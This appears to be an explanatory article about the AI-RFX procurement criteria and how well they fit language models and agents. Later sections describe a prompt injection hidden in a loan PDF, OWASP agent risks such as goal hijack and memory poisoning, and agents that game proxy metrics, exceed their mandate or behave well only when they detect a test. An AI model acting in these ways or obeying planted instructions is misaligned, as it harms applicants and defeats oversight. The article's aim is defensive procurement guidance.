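The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning now presents AI-RFX as criteria for buying AI and the maturity model as a tool for organisations that run AI. A team that runs AI can apply version 1.0 to itself by replacing "the supplier" with "we".

There is a good case for assessing software built in-house too, because a procurement checklist only covers software that is bought. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) cites a count showing that US federal agencies had built 84 of their AI tools themselves, more than half of the total. In Brazil, at least 33 of 44 tools were built in-house. A government attorney told Zick and colleagues that this reliance on in-house development was a significant obstacle to using the World Economic Forum's checklist in Brazil.

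Most of the questions work unchanged, but a few lose their point:

- Question 1.7 is about the hardware a customer needs, which an in-house team already knows or decides for itself.
- Question 7.4 is about handing the technology over to the customer. It is still useful if one team builds the system and another runs it, but otherwise there is no handover.
- One red flag under 4.13 is outsourcing a large part of the core software. That is worrying in a company that sells AI, but for a hospital or a bank it is an ordinary decision.

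The questions about staff expertise take on a different purpose, since a team that finds a gap can train or hire people instead of choosing another supplier. Given the disagreements in Portugal, it makes sense for engineers, managers and lawyers to answer separately and then compare their answers. The questions they answer differently are probably the ones to investigate first.

### Has anyone used AI-RFX?

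There is almost no public evidence that anyone has used the framework to make a decision. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning's framework in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but in December 2025 the entry had no use cases, only an invitation to submit one. The listing is not an endorsement, because the OECD does not vet the tools. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, counted 938 tools in the catalogue in July 2025.

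The code repository, unchanged since its first day, had seven stars (a kind of bookmark) in August 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The star count is a weak measure of interest in the framework, because the repository never contained the questions and procurement managers rarely visit code-hosting sites.

Saucedo told NumFOCUS that the Institute's tools had gained traction "beyond the data science community", but he did not name a buyer in the interview. The Institute invited users of version 1.0 to send in practical examples, but its framework pages do not contain any. Some companies may have used AI-RFX privately, since companies seldom publish their supplier questionnaires. But without a named user or a published case, readers cannot tell whether it changed a purchase.

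### What research has found about similar tools

AI-RFX is not unusual in this respect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and controlled experiments in only two. They have therefore learned a good deal about what practitioners think of these tools but very little about the tools' effects.

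The review shows some progress since early studies, in which practitioners had often never heard of the tools researchers showed them and fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work. More recently, practitioners have adapted checklist items to their own projects, and some leading firms have added responsible AI criteria to their procurement. But more than 120 of the papers report that people lack the expertise to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it low priority.

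Deng and colleagues also describe practitioners who misuse their tools. Some ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding the metrics, and data scientists trusted charts from explanation tools without being able to interpret the charts. A supplier can therefore satisfy question 2.4 by truthfully saying that it uses SHAP, and still draw the wrong conclusion from SHAP's output.

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools drawn from 1,313 papers and five earlier reviews. Only 36.3% of the tools, or about 82, had any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that untested tools can create a false sense of assurance. They excluded tools available only on special request, as the full AI-RFX templates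 once were.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative and done in a lab, and they measured whether people could use the tool. Few addressed effectiveness, meaning whether the tool causes the change its makers want. To show that AI-RFX is effective, a study would need to find that buyers who use its questions end up with better systems than similar buyers who do not.

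Ferreira and colleagues report that Schuster and colleagues, in a 2021 review, found 15 maturity models for assessing AI in organisations. Schuster's team considered only three of them comprehensive and scientifically developed, and found none that had been proven in practice.

Some tools have at least been tried out. The World Economic Forum launched its procurement toolkit in June 2020, and its partner centre in Brazil ran two pilots in São Paulo in 2021 that together covered seven of the guidelines. The city's metro wanted a system that used cameras and sensors on trains to predict when tracks need maintenance. Using the toolkit, it adopted a new kind of procurement, set up an independent board of specialists and carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. The Hospital das Clínicas, which wanted to connect more than 60 IT systems, reorganised its departments and developed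 a platform with better standards for privacy and anonymisation.

These are real changes, but only in how two institutions prepared. The metro was still "preparing to buy" its system in May 2022 (World Economic Forum, 2022), so the pilot could not show whether the toolkit had led to a better purchase. There was also no comparison with a similar institution that did not use the toolkit. The World Economic Forum itself called for more evidence and proposed indicators for judging later pilots.

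The toolkit's trials also exposed problems that reading a checklist would not reveal. Officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore told Zick and colleagues about purchases that escaped review. In one city, a study that used cameras and AI to analyse parking in an over-policed neighbourhood cost too little to trigger the full procurement process. Elsewhere, an agency bought software for managing welfare cases without realising that AI would decide the order in which staff saw the cases. AI-RFX could fail in the same way, because a buyer has to know that a product contains machine learning before sending the questions.

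The Portuguese pilot is closer to the maturity model. Ferreira and colleagues tested their 57 questions on 19 people in three companies and two research centres between June 2023 and January 2024. Overall, 44% of the ratings were at the reactive level and 33% at the proactive level. A translation company whose whole business is AI received the highest ratings. This would be expected if the questions measure real differences between organisations, although such a company may also be better at describing itself.

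After the researchers presented the resulting report in person, 17 of the 19 respondents found it very clear. All five organisations said they intended to act on some of the recommendations and repeat the exercise in one to three years. The researchers chose the organisations partly for convenience and did not follow up to see what they did.

Ferreira and colleagues improved the questionnaire after a small trial with two other organisations. They rewrote several statements and replaced the yes-or-no answers with a four-point scale. A similar trial of AI-RFX would probably have revealed the duplicate question numbers and the red flag that is worded backwards.

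## Do the questions fit language models and AI agents?

In version 1.0, the Institute for Ethical AI assumes that the supplier trains its own model to make one kind of prediction, often from the buyer's data. It has buyers ask how long it takes to build a model "from scratch" (question 1.6), how the inputs produce a prediction (2.2) and whether the supplier can retrain earlier versions (4.2). A company that trained a loan model on 8,000 past applications can answer all three.

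In 2026 a lender might instead buy an assistant that summarises each application and drafts a letter to the applicant. The supplier probably pays for access to a large language model, which another company trained on huge amounts of text for general use, and adds its own prompts (written instructions) and a connection to the lender's records. If the assistant can also email applicants for missing documents and close an application when the applicant stops replying, it is an AI agent, because it acts through software tools with some authority of its own.

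The buyer questions the supplier, but a third company, the model's developer, now has many of the answers. *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of lecture slides from Dalhousie University, lists "opaque supply chains" among the reasons buying AI differs from buying other software. It recommends getting documentation from the companies further up the chain and controlling how changes reach the product.

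### Sorting the 2018 questions

The Institute has not put a question-by-question update on its site, so the sorting below is an independent analysis of version 1.0. Well over half of the questions apply to language models and AI agents with little change. Most of the problems are in the first four criteria, which deal most directly with the model.

| Fit | Examples from version 1.0 | What to ask about a product built on another company's model |
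|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Audit trails (2.1), rollback (4.5), access control (5.1, 8.7), human review (6.1 to 6.5) | The same questions, with prompts and generated text included in the records |
| Needs rewording | Feature importance (2.2 to 2.4), retraining (4.2), reproducing errors (4.6) | Can a person check the output against its sources? Can the supplier fix and restore the model version, prompts and settings? |
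| Supplier may be unable to answer | Cost of building a model (1.6), representative training data (3.1), privacy of training data (5.3) | What has the developer disclosed, and what has the supplier tested for itself? |

Some of the questions that still apply matter more than they did in 2018. For example, confidential information in logs (question 8.6) is a bigger concern because staff now paste whole documents into prompts, which the supplier may store.

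Questions about retraining most clearly need rewording. If a customer complains in June about a letter from March, the supplier cannot retrain the developer's model, but it can "pin" a version, meaning it keeps using one release until it has tested the next. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's *Nine commitments for responsible AI* recommends pinning prompts and configuration as well as models. This is sensible because changing one sentence in a prompt can alter every letter. But the developer can withdraw the old release, so the buyer should ask how long it will stay available.

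Errors are also harder to reproduce. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same application can produce two different letters. The supplier needs to save the settings that control this randomness, where the developer allows it, along with all the input the model received. For an agent, that input includes web pages and database records, which may have changed since.

Feature importance works poorly for long texts. For a loan model with 12 inputs, a tool such as SHAP gives 12 numbers per decision. A 300-word summary of a 2,000-word application has 600,000 pairs of input and output words, and a loan officer could not learn from a table of their influence that the summary left out a debt. It is more useful for the assistant to link each claim to a passage in the application, so the officer can check it. Asking the model why it wrote something is less reliable, and the Institute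 lists "stated reasoning diverging from actual behaviour" as a failure.

A supplier may be unable to answer question 3.1, on representative training data, because the developer keeps the data secret. A truthful "no" also does little to help the buyer choose between bidders, since every bidder using the same model has to give the same answer. Buyers can test the system's behaviour instead. The lender could submit identical applications under a man's and a woman's name and compare the letters. Such tests reveal some effects of skewed data without access to the data, but only for the groups and cases tested.

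The red flag under 4.13, read strictly, would count against almost every product of this kind, because the supplier has outsourced the core of its software. The exception for "a sensible reason" keeps the question usable, since few companies can afford to train a leading model. A better question would be which outside models and tools the product depends on, and whether the supplier could switch.

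### When the system can act

Even the questions that carry over don't fully cover agents. Rollback restores an earlier model, but it does not reopen files the agent closed or recall emails it sent. Human review in version 1.0 mostly means checking outputs, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks. Access control needs to cover the agent as well as the staff, because if the agent uses an employee's account, nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted.

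Agents also add security risks. An applicant could hide a sentence in a PDF telling the assistant to mark the file as approved, and the assistant might follow it. The closest question in version 1.0 is 8.5, on adversarial attacks, but a supplier could answer it without considering hidden instructions.

*Agentic & ML Security*, from the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety, presents the Institute's own security reference, the MLSecOps Top 10, which matches ten common software vulnerabilities with their machine learning equivalents. Broken access control, for instance, becomes an unrestricted model endpoint, which anyone who finds the model's address can use. Version 1.0 covers unrestricted endpoints under 8.7, but it has no question about the list's supply-chain category, which concerns weaknesses in code that the supplier takes from others. This omission is serious for a product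 assembled from other companies' parts.

The MLSecOps list deals with the systems around models. For agents the Institute refers to a second list, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released in December 2025. Saucedo was on its expert review board. The Institute pairs five of the risks on that list with controls, and a buyer can turn these into questions fairly directly:

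- For goal hijack, the risk in the PDF example, does the supplier separate outside content from instructions and require approval for consequential actions?
- For abuse of identity and privileges, does each agent have its own identity and only the access its task needs?
- For unsafe components, does the supplier verify the models and tools that an agent may load?
- For poisoned memory, does the supplier keep customers' stored data apart and record where each item came from?
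- For cascading failures, are there limits on an agent's retries, spending and power to delegate?

### The 2026 revision

By August 2026 the Institute had added "Alignment & Safety" to its name and rewritten its principles. It now addresses them to "deployers, integrators and fine-tuners" (fine-tuners train an existing model further on narrower data) instead of technologists in general, and says separately where the duties of companies that train models differ. The new categories describe the lender's supplier much better.

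| Original principle | Principle in 2026 | A failure or control the Institute now lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human augmentation | Human Augmentation by Oversight | Agents that exceed their mandate; human review "in name only" |
| 2. Bias evaluation | Fairness by Calibration | Bias inherited from the underlying model |
| 3. Explainability by justification | Explainability by Justification | Stated reasoning that differs from behaviour |
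| 4. Reproducible operations | Provenance by Reproducibility | Pinned models, prompts and configuration |
| 5. Displacement strategy | Reskilling by Design | No retraining paths for affected workers |
| 6. Practical accuracy | Evaluation by Observability | Benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions |
| 7. Trust by privacy | Trust by Privacy | One user's data appearing in another user's session |
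| 8. Data risk awareness | Safety by Security | Agents with permissions beyond their task |
| None | Human Alignment by Intent | No definition of what the system must never pursue |

The procurement criteria have changed less. The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning still asks suppliers for training time and resources, and for feature importance "where relevant". Its criterion on reproducible operations covers model versions but does not mention prompts. The principles contain more current advice, so anyone buying a product based on a language model should read them alongside the criteria.

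### Human Alignment by Intent

The ninth principle is a commitment to check whether a system pursues "what was intended rather than what was measured". The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's *Human Alignment by Intent* describes three ways a capable system can pass its evaluations and still go wrong. It can optimise a stand-in that stops matching the real goal outside training, it can behave differently when it detects a test, or someone can repurpose it for harm. The lender's agent would show the first problem if the supplier rewarded it for closing files quickly and it learned to close files that applicants were still working on.

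The Institute puts the operator's intent first, but adds that a system can faithfully pursue an objective and still do harm, so the values it serves must extend to the people its actions affect. An agent that perfectly carries out a lender's wish to turn away complaints would satisfy the operator's intent but not the requirement to consider the people complaining.

The three listed failure modes are all failures of the team that runs the system. The team never defined what the system must not pursue, cannot interrupt a high-risk system once it is running, or never revisits the objectives as conditions change. The controls are periodic reviews of objectives, audits of live behaviour against the stated intent, and monitoring for a gap between the metric and the intended outcome. The lender could apply the last control by tracking how many closed files applicants ask to reopen.

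The Institute commits to testing for deception "where reasonable", but none of the three controls is a test for deception. The first failure mode also covers a system's goals but not its methods. Trumbull (2026), in *An ethicist’s take*, argued that the debate about AI risk pays too little attention to methods. His example was an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he wanted companies and policymakers to decide in advance what agents may not treat as a tool. A buyer could ask for a list of forbidden goals and a list of forbidden methods.

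The Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning acknowledges that its eight procurement criteria "do not yet cover" the ninth principle, on alignment, because the criteria concern how a system is built and alignment concerns what it is pursuing. This slightly understates what version 1.0 covers, since Question 1.2, on whether the supplier's metrics fit the buyer's objective, already addresses part of the difference between what a team measures and what it intends. But version 1.0 includes nothing about deception or whether anyone can stop the system.

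### The two drafts for agents

The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety plans to fill the gap with two new documents. *The Agentic RFX Framework* would have buyers ask for evidence about an agent's mandate (what it may do and on whose authority), human oversight, alignment with intent, and security based on the OWASP list. It would leave the existing eight criteria unchanged.

The Agentic Maturity Model would cover the organisation that runs the agents. The Institute for Ethical AI was considering five areas: identity and access, the design of mandates and approvals, memory and data governance, the ability to observe what agents do, and failure containment.

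In August 2026 the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety described both documents as unratified, and neither page contained any questions for a supplier. The Institute also lists both in an overview of its frameworks, without stating that it has ratified either. The overview calls the first "procurement criteria", without the word "draft", so a buyer could easily mistake it for a finished document.

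Governments have moved faster. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, wrote AI-specific contract language that was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Australian Government has extended its technical standard for AI with an addendum on agents, which covers all five areas of the Institute's draft model.

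The Australian text is much more specific. Under its design criteria, agencies "must" give each agent a unique identity, restrict its access and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. The Australian Government says only that agencies "should" maintain approvals for high-impact tools, which seems too lenient for an agent that can spend money or delete records. The addendum is for agencies that build or use agents, so a buyer has to rephrase its criteria as questions to a supplier, but that is still easier than working from the Institute's list of topics.

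The Australian Government wants systems to produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" for human reviewers, but the Institute warns that an agent's stated reasoning can differ from its behaviour. A buyer should therefore ask for a log of the agent's actions, recorded by software the agent cannot edit, and treat the agent's stated reasoning as supporting evidence.

### Can a supplier prove alignment on a form?

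Parts of the ninth principle suit a questionnaire well. A supplier can hand over its written list of forbidden goals and the minutes of its last review of objectives. It can also stop an agent halfway through a task while the buyer watches, and show what happens to the unfinished work.

A supplier can show that it is able to restore an old model by doing so in front of the buyer. Tests for deception and misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions) give less direct evidence. An agent that passes a deception test has behaved well during the test, but so would an agent that behaves well only when it detects one. *The Machine Learning Engineer Newsletter*, published by the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety, with which Saucedo is associated, listed a related headline, "Cheating in Frontier Model Evaluations", on 2 August 2026.

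A supplier can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for deception?" whether its tests are good or bad, but the quality of the tests determines how much a pass reduces the risk. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden fault and the tests never fail a sound agent. If the tests catch 90% of faulty agents, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If they catch half, the chance is still about 5%. If faulty agents always recognise the test and behave well during it, the chance stays at 10%.

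It is more useful to ask what the tests have caught. A supplier could build a version of its agent with a known fault, such as closing files early whenever no reviewer is assigned, and have colleagues who don't know about the fault run the usual tests. If they miss it, the tests are weak, and if they find it, the buyer learns that the tests catch faults of that kind, though the agent could still have subtler ones. The supplier depends on the model's developer for any test that requires access to the model's inner workings.

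Limiting what an agent can do helps even if the tests don't work. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment and Safety's *K8s Agent OS (KAOS)* is free software for running agents. It can give each agent its own identity and restrict which tools and data it can access. The Institute for Ethical AI says KAOS's controls, which include spending limits and human approval, "implement Principle 09". This overstates what they do, because a spending limit caps the damage from an agent with the wrong goal but does not reveal the goal. The security features are also off by default, so a supplier that says it uses KAOS should show that it has turned them on.
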